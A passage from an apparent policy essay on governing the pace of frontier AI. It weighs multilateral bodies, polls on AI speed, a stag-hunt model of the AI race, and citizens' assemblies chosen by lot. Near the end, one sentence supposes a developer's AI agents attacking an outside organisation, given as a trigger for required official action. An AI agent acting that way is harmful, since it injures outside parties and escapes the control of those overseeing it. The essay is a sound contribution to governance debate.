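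The alternatives to a multilateral body also represent people poorly. A farmer in Vietnam has little influence over the Vietnamese government, but she has none over Congress or Anthropic's board. If a multilateral body would represent her badly, that is a reason to improve the body, but only a weak reason to leave the decision to AI companies in San Francisco.

One way to improve representation in multilateral bodies would be to let countries send delegates who don't answer to their governments. The International Labour Organization has done this since 1919. Each country sends four delegates to its annual conference, two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. Each delegate votes separately, so the workers' delegate can vote against the government.

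The system works much worse where the government controls the unions. In the 1920s, other workers' delegates objected repeatedly to the man Mussolini's government sent to represent Italian workers, but the conference seated him. An AI body could give such seats to citizens chosen by lot, although a dictatorship could interfere with the lottery too.

### Whether universal bodies are too slow

Talks among nearly two hundred governments can last for decades. Chesterman describes how members of a UN weapons convention took up autonomous weapons in 2014. A group of government experts has met every year since 2017, but its members still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. A treaty on "frontier AI" could easily stall over how to define the term.

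Governments acted much faster on the ozone layer. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in May 1985, governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it came into force in January 1989. Members could then tighten its limits at a meeting, and the new limits took effect about six months after members were notified. A treaty on AI training could work the same way. It might take years to negotiate, but members could later change a capability threshold without another treaty.

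The comparison makes AI look easier to regulate than it is. Chemical companies had substitutes for the harmful chemicals, or were close to developing them, and could sell those instead. A frontier developer has no similar substitute for its next model.

Governments could also start with something smaller than a limit, such as telling each other about serious incidents or large training runs. They would have to do this anyway to enforce a limit. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, analysed 714 policy documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO. It recommends cooperating in specific areas instead of waiting for everyone to agree on broad principles.

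This is sensible advice, but governments might never move beyond the easy areas. For example, a government can report incidents for years without agreeing to slow AI development.

### When the powerful stay out

A country with no frontier developers has little to lose by supporting a halt, while a country that has them may lose its lead. Chesterman found a similar pattern in the talks on autonomous weapons, where the governments most able to use the weapons tended to be the least willing to make even non-binding commitments. In January 2026 Trump ordered the US to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the UN's main scientific body on climate change, so he is unlikely to be eager to join a new one with power over American companies.

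*Silicon Sovereigns* notes that campaigners in the twentieth century tried to put aviation and then atomic energy under international control, and failed both times. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage dangerous nuclear facilities, and insisted that no country should be able to veto its own punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb in 1949. The IAEA, founded in 1957, had far weaker powers, which both governments could accept.

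Other countries may be able to make staying out less attractive. The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, claims in *The Essential Convergence* (2026) that countries that mainly consume AI can bargain with access to their markets and minerals.

The history of the Montreal Protocol gives this claim some support. Neither China nor India had joined by 1989, and together they had about two billion people, most of whom didn't yet own a refrigerator. If those people had bought refrigerators that used the old chemicals, they would have undone much of what other countries had achieved. At the 1990 meeting that adopted the double majority, richer countries also agreed to a fund that would pay for the switch to safer chemicals. China joined the next year and India the year after.

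But China and India could have wrecked the treaty by producing the harmful chemicals themselves. A country with no frontier developer can't make a similar threat, so its only leverage is whatever the developers want from it.

Developers want customers. Altman said in 2025 that India was ChatGPT's second-largest market. Later that year, OpenAI gave Indian users a year's free subscription to one of its paid plans, which suggests it was hoping for future revenue more than earning it. India could threaten to cut off that revenue, but carrying out the threat would deprive its own companies of tools that foreign competitors still had. The threat would be more believable if Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria made it at the same time.

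Minerals give leverage mainly to whoever refines them. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines around 70 per cent of the world's cobalt and restricted exports in 2025, but China refines most cobalt, and batteries are its largest use. China's own restrictions on rare earths that year were much more effective because it refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply, and they helped bring the American government to a trade truce. Minerals can therefore influence American policy, but the best example comes from a country that already has its own frontier developers and a permanent seat on the Security Council.

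An academic article reprinted in HK01's *世界AI大會．二｜西方敘事下 南南合作是全球南方訴求實現機制* (2026) argues that regional standards and shared computing centres would strengthen developing countries in negotiations over AI rules. A common standard would let them grant or refuse access to a whole region's market, and their own computing centres would make refusing less harmful to them.

The United States can also use access to put pressure on other countries. In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica agreement, and later became a founder of WAICO. Sytnik reports that American officials have drafted a warning that countries joining the Chinese system may lose their place in the American one. The warning is still only a draft, and Kazakhstan produces about 40 per cent of the world's uranium, so it may be able to stay in both.

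## Citizens' assemblies and public opinion

Governments vote in multilateral bodies on behalf of their citizens, but few have asked those citizens how fast AI should develop. Pollsters have asked, mostly in the United States.

### What people say about the pace

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026:

| Pollster | Dates | Sample | Too fast, or should slow or stop | About right | Too slow, or should speed up |
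|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | 77% | 14% | 5% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | 71% | 21% | 1% |

The size of the majority depends heavily on the question. CBS asked what American companies should do about the speed of AI research and development, and 55 per cent wanted them to slow down or stop. About a week later, Quinnipiac asked whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", and 77 per cent chose one or the other. Quinnipiac's wording gives a reason for slowing down and implies that the slowdown would be temporary. Fox News asked in January about the use of AI, not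 its development, so the difference between its result and the October one doesn't show whether opinion changed.

People can also think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to slow it down. In the October poll, 59 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, but only 41 per cent of Republicans in the CBS poll wanted companies to slow down or stop. None of the five questions mentioned a drawback of slowing down, such as delayed medical cures or China taking the lead, so some of this support might disappear if people had to weigh one.

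Americans are less clear about who should act. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reports that nearly eight in ten think it is urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation. But in one survey he cites, respondents trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to handle safeguards. Democrats and independents had especially little trust in the government. Rose thinks this is probably because Republicans control Washington. If he is right, some of this distrust will shift to Republicans when Democrats regain control.

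Public opinion is different in some countries outside the West. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in early 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. In India, 89 per cent trusted their own country to regulate AI, as did 74 per cent in Indonesia but only 44 per cent in the United States. In the median country, only 37 per cent trusted the United States to regulate AI and 27 per cent trusted China, the two countries whose governments have the most power over the pace of AI development.

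Some of these opinions rest on very little information. Only 14 per cent of Indians and 12 per cent of Kenyans told Pew they had heard or read a lot about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, against 39 per cent of Americans. However, Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country's population. In these surveys, neither Pew nor Ipsos asked how fast AI should develop, so the results can't show that the world wants it to slow down.

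### Why approval isn't authority

Even a perfectly accurate poll couldn't give anyone the right to set the pace of AI development. If 77 per cent of Americans want a slowdown, Congress has a good reason to consider one. But the people polled haven't authorised anyone to decide how long it should last, they can't remove whoever decides, and the pollster didn't ask anyone abroad. Polls about trust are better evidence of perceived legitimacy than polls about speed, since someone can want slower AI and still think Anthropic has no right to impose it.

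Political scientists have studied perceived legitimacy by randomly assigning people different descriptions of the same international organisation. In an experiment published by Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg in 2019, covering four countries in different parts of the world, both good procedures and good results made people think better of an organisation. A new AI body could adopt good procedures immediately, but its most important result would be preventing a catastrophe, which is hard to demonstrate.

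Dellmuth and Tallberg published another experiment in 2021, with almost 10,000 people in three countries, that varied who praised or criticised the organisation. National governments and campaign groups influenced people more than the organisation itself did, and criticism had more effect than praise. Neither experiment was about AI. If the results carry over, a new body could lose much of its American support after a few hostile posts from Trump, even if its procedures were no worse, and that shouldn't change whether it has a right to rule.

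Citizens' assemblies bring together ordinary people chosen by lot to hear evidence, deliberate, and recommend or decide. People also like the idea more when they expect to like the outcome, as Pilet and colleagues found in a 2023 study of 15 Western European countries. A world assembly that voted to speed up AI might therefore lose many of its current supporters.

### Landemore and Tang's stag hunt

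Landemore, Sorota and Tang recommended citizens' assemblies for AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). On 23 September 2026, eleven days after Amodei's first essay, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, published *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* in the magazine Noema. They want an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both frontier developers and national governments.

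American AI companies are racing each other within a larger race between the United States and China. The companies' main argument against binding rules at home is the fear that China will win, so ending the international race would also take away their best excuse for the domestic one.

Landemore and Tang think these races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people see them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each could leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who expects someone else to leave will go after one too. In the AI race, the stag is a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

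Suppose five companies each choose whether to hold back or race. A company that holds back gets 10 if the other four do the same and 0 if any of them races. A company that races gets 4 whatever the others do. Let p be the chance that any one competitor holds back, and suppose that competitors decide independently. The chance that all four hold back is then p⁴, and a company should hold back if

10 × p⁴ ≥ 4.

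So p⁴ must be at least 0.4, which means each company needs about 80 per cent confidence in every other company. With the same payoffs, two governments would need only 40 per cent confidence in each other, while ten companies would need 90 per cent.

The answer also depends on how much a lead is worth. If a company values racing at 9 instead of 4, it needs to be 97 per cent confident that each of the others will hold back before it does so itself. If it values racing at 12, it should race even when it is certain that everyone else will hold back. Landemore and Tang assume that a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead because the race might ruin the winner too. Someone who thinks the danger is small has no reason to accept this assumption, and Trump's remark "Whoever wins AI, wins" suggests that he doesn't accept it.

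Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both governments. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds the condition that each side must be confident enough that the other is constrained. She would rely on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which don't require the two governments to trust each other.

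### Whether an assembly would supply the confidence

Landemore and Tang think companies and governments will hold back only if they have verification and a witness that everyone believes. Embedded evaluators could do some of the verification, but Landemore and Tang doubt that a rival government would believe evaluators the developers had engaged, especially when those evaluators apply the developers' own risk thresholds.

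Verification can help even if it makes nobody more trustworthy. Suppose evaluators detect a company that has started racing early enough for the others to respond, so that a company left behind gets 3 instead of 0. Holding back is then worthwhile if

10 × p⁴ + 3 × (1 − p⁴) ≥ 4,

and the confidence each company needs in every other falls from 80 per cent to about 61 per cent. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly argue that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on frontier development. If so, good inspectors could provide much of the assurance. A hundred people chosen by lot can't find a hidden training run, though they could appoint the inspectors, which might make the inspectors' reports easier to believe.

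An assembly might also change how the companies' decisions depend on each other. Because everyone would be watching it, if it named a particular limit and a starting date, each company might expect the other four either to all comply or to all ignore it. In the extreme case, where the other four always make the same choice, a company needs only 40 per cent confidence that they will hold back.

A citizens' assembly could name a limit and a date, but this only works if companies expect their competitors to take the assembly seriously. They have little reason to expect that if the assembly has never met. A statute or treaty could also name a limit and a date, and governments could punish anyone who broke it. The assembly's advantage is that it might produce a proposal while governments are still refusing to.

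Persuading Washington and Beijing would be harder, because both would need to trust how the Chinese members were recruited. If organisers drew 100 members in proportion to world population, about 17 would be Chinese. The Chinese government could refuse to let organisers recruit them, and an assembly without them could hardly claim to represent humanity. Beijing could also insist on helping to choose them, but then American officials would doubt that they were speaking freely.

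### Choosing members by lot

A fair lottery gives every person the same chance of taking part, but it doesn't give every country a member. In 100 people drawn at random from the whole world, a country with 1 per cent of humanity, such as Germany or Turkey, has no member with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37 per cent. For a country with 0.1 per cent of humanity, such as Togo, the figure is about 90 per cent. Even the United States, with 4 per cent, would have no member in about one draw out of 60.

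Chance can also change an assembly's decision. If 55 per cent of humanity wanted AI to slow down and 45 per cent didn't, a random group of 100 would have about a 13 per cent chance of containing a majority against slowing down. With 1,000 members, that chance falls below one in a thousand, and the chance that Germany has no member falls to about one in 23,000. But 1,000 people can't hold one conversation, so they would have to deliberate in small groups and combine the results.

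Stratified selection reduces the role of chance by dividing the population into groups and drawing a set number of people from each. If the organisers reserve one seat for Germany, its chance of having no member falls from 37 per cent to zero. They can't do this for all 193 UN members with only 100 seats, so Togo would have to share seats with its neighbours. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because even the German member would have no mandate from Germans and no way to find out what most of them think.

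Organisers can also match the world's mix of ages, sexes and levels of education. But two sexes, four age groups, three levels of education and seven regions make 168 combinations, too many for 100 seats, so organisers usually match the total for each characteristic rather than fill every combination. They could also match people's attitudes to AI, but they would need reliable figures on those attitudes, and the results of five American polls differed by more than 20 percentage points.

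People without a member in the assembly could still contribute. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) considered one design that combines a core assembly chosen by lot with community assemblies that people organise themselves. Residents of Lomé, for example, could hold one and send its conclusions to the core members. This would bring in more views, but the people who organise meetings about AI are unlikely to be typical, so the core assembly would have to treat the results as evidence rather than votes.

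### What earlier trials did

According to DemocracyNext's *AI Governance*, the OECD had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies by November 2021, on subjects from abortion to city planning. Hardly any of them involved more than one country.

The best-known worldwide citizens' assembly is the Global Assembly, which dealt with climate change in late 2021. Its organisers picked 100 places by a lottery weighted by population. Local groups in each place found several willing people, often by approaching them in the street, and a second lottery picked 100 members who roughly matched the world's population in age, sex, education, region and attitude to climate change. The local groups also helped with translation and internet access, so people who were poor or illiterate could take part.

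The Global Assembly's members deliberated online for 68 hours over 11 weeks. During the COP26 climate talks in Glasgow, they published a declaration whose proposals included making the large-scale destruction of nature a crime. Governments had no duty to reply, and the declaration had no obvious effect on what they agreed. The assembly is good evidence that choosing members by worldwide lottery is practical, but it gives little reason to expect governments to act on what such an assembly recommends.

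Companies have also run trials. In 2022 Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team to bring together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, who discussed harassment in its virtual reality platform in small online groups. Meta then held two forums on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people, Landemore writes. In the 2023 forum, majorities in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States accepted that a chatbot could draw on past conversations as long as users knew.

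Anthropic ran an experiment with less deliberation in 2023. Working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow. Participants wrote statements and voted on each other's, but didn't discuss them. Anthropic merged similar statements, turned the popular ones into a written constitution and trained a model on it. The public's constitution overlapped with the company's own by about half, and the model was less biased in some areas. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

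A Taiwanese assembly had more effect. In 2024, fraudsters were using faked videos of well-known people in online advertisements. According to Tang, the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking what to do, then chose 447 people to mirror the population. They met online in 44 groups of about ten, with an AI system that displayed transcripts, prompted quiet people to speak and stopped interruptions. A group could put forward a proposal only if all its members could live with it. Tang says more than 85 per cent of members were happy with the final package and the rest could live with it, and within two months the government was regulating the advertisements by law.

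Tang also cites official figures showing that these scams fell by more than 94 per cent in 2025. She helped organise the assembly, so she isn't a neutral judge of it, and other measures may have contributed to the fall. The law still changed impressively quickly, partly because the government wanted to act and hardly anyone defends fraud.

Organisers filled about one seat for every 450 phone numbers they contacted. They can correct for age and sex among the volunteers, but people who answer a text message about AI policy are probably more interested in the subject than the general public.

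Taiwan's consent rule would cause more problems in a debate about pace. Tang says that under this rule, tables never put forward the most drastic proposals. In the Quinnipiac poll, 19 per cent of Americans wanted developers to keep their current pace or go faster. If organisers drew tables of ten from that public, only about 12 per cent of the tables (0.81¹⁰) would have no one who held that view. At the others, supporters of a slowdown would have to win over every opponent. Developers would continue training in the meantime, so requiring everyone's consent would favour the present pace. If training stopped until every table agreed to resume it, the same rule would favour a halt.

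### Who sets the question and who pays

Meta asked the public about harassment and chatbots, and Anthropic asked about Claude's values, but neither asked whether it should train its next model. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that developers ask the public how to adjust AI but never whether it should exist, and then decide for themselves whether to use the answers. It calls the result little more than "market research".

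This fairly describes the company trials, but it isn't a good reason to reject assemblies, because someone other than a company can choose the question. Since 2019 the German-speaking part of Belgium has had a permanent council of citizens chosen by lot, which picks subjects for separate assemblies to discuss. The regional parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any of them. A council like this could ask whether anyone should train a model beyond the present frontier, even if every developer would prefer a question about how chatbots should behave.

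Landemore's quick online consultation has a different weakness, because it would depend on the developers' own chatbots to collect and summarise what people want. She acknowledges that models can distort the answers. The Economist compared 25 frontier models with a values survey covering 88 countries and found that the models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent. Landemore suggests having several models debate to produce a record of their disagreements, though she admits that a few companies would still control them all.

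A developer that funded an assembly could also threaten to stop paying, much as it could if it paid its own evaluators. A compulsory levy on all frontier developers would be safer, but a government would have to collect it. Landemore wants the UN to convene the final global assembly so that the companies don't own it. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to build citizen deliberation into international AI governance, has made recommendations for the UN's next Global Dialogue. The UN would be a more independent host than OpenAI, but it depends on contributions from governments, including the United States and China.

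### Expertise and enforcement

Most people chosen by lot for a citizens' assembly know little about AI at first, but they can learn, as residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned about gene splicing in 1976. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans who would spend three months learning about AI before serving for two years. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from a pool that would include any public submission with at least 100,000 signatures.

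Frazier proposes that experts from government and industry prepare the training material for assembly members. That gives the experts a lot of influence, since a briefing can make a slowdown look reckless or obviously right without containing any false statements. An assembly on the pace of AI development should let supporters and opponents of a slowdown each choose some of the witnesses, and let members call others.

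The harder problem is getting developers to obey. Frazier would use federal contracts. A developer could ignore the council's constitutions, but it would lose access to contracts that required one. His proposal concerns the values of AI models, but Congress could also require contractors to follow a limit on training. This would give an American council some power. A world assembly would gain power this way only if governments agreed to follow the assembly's decisions when they bought AI.

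According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and Tasioulas have suggested replacing OpenAI's appointed directors with an assembly of people chosen by lot from all over the world, or adding those people to the board. Directors can stop a training run, so this assembly could enforce its decisions. But in 2023 OpenAI's employees forced the appointed directors to take Altman back, and they would probably be no more obedient to directors chosen by lot. An assembly at one company also couldn't slow down the others.

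Landemore hopes a longer process would produce a global constitution, though she accepts that no court could enforce it. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments break every day but campaigners can cite against them. She also expects countries that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. But the American government controls much of the chip supply and opposes a slowdown, so it is hard to see who would impose that penalty on the United States.

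Governments don't always keep their promises to citizens' assemblies. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate assembly of 150 French citizens "without filter". He rejected three of the 149 proposals immediately and weakened others, and the members later gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken up their work. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The referendum allowed the whole electorate to authorise the change the assembly had recommended, and no worldwide equivalent exists.

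An assembly also disbands when its work is done. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to random selection and deliberation, and should look instead at enduring democratic publics. Trade unions and political parties, for example, can press the same demand for decades. A developer that disliked an assembly's limit on the speed of AI development could wait until the assembly disbanded, unless a lasting group took up its cause.

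### Setting bounds and reviewing decisions

A citizens' assembly can influence the speed of AI development without choosing it. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that assemblies could agree in advance on limits to what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. Agreeing on the limits beforehand would avoid some of the difficulty of deliberating in a hurry.

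For example, members might decide that officials may halt frontier training for up to six months if they publish their evidence, but that only a legislature may extend the halt. They might also decide that no company may use a new model to build its successor until outsiders have tested it. To make these decisions, members must judge how much risk and how much official power people should have to live with, but they do not need to know how much computing power makes a model dangerous.

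An assembly's bounds would be much more useful if anybody could check whether officials kept to them, as with a time limit or a duty to publish. Bounds that depend on estimates of risk are easier to evade. For example, an assembly could say that a year's delay is acceptable if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least one percentage point, but experts disagree so widely about the risk that officials could probably find a respectable estimate to support whatever they already wanted to do.

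Even if the assembly sets bounds, officials still have a lot of freedom. Under the six-month rule, a president who opposed any slowdown could do nothing and stay within the bounds. To prevent that, the assembly would need to say when officials *must* act as well as when they may. For instance, it could require them to respond publicly within two weeks whenever a developer's agents attack an outside organisation.

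A review can't undo a catastrophe, so it is most useful for near misses and for pauses that may have lasted too long. Reviewers could have examined OpenAI's 11-day pause and asked why the company alone decided that its repairs were good enough. They would need a legal right to see documents and question executives, which only a government can give them. A legislature could also require any halt to end if reviewers found that officials had exceeded their authority. Drawing new members for each review would make the reviewers harder to influence, because lobbyists can't cultivate people before they are chosen.
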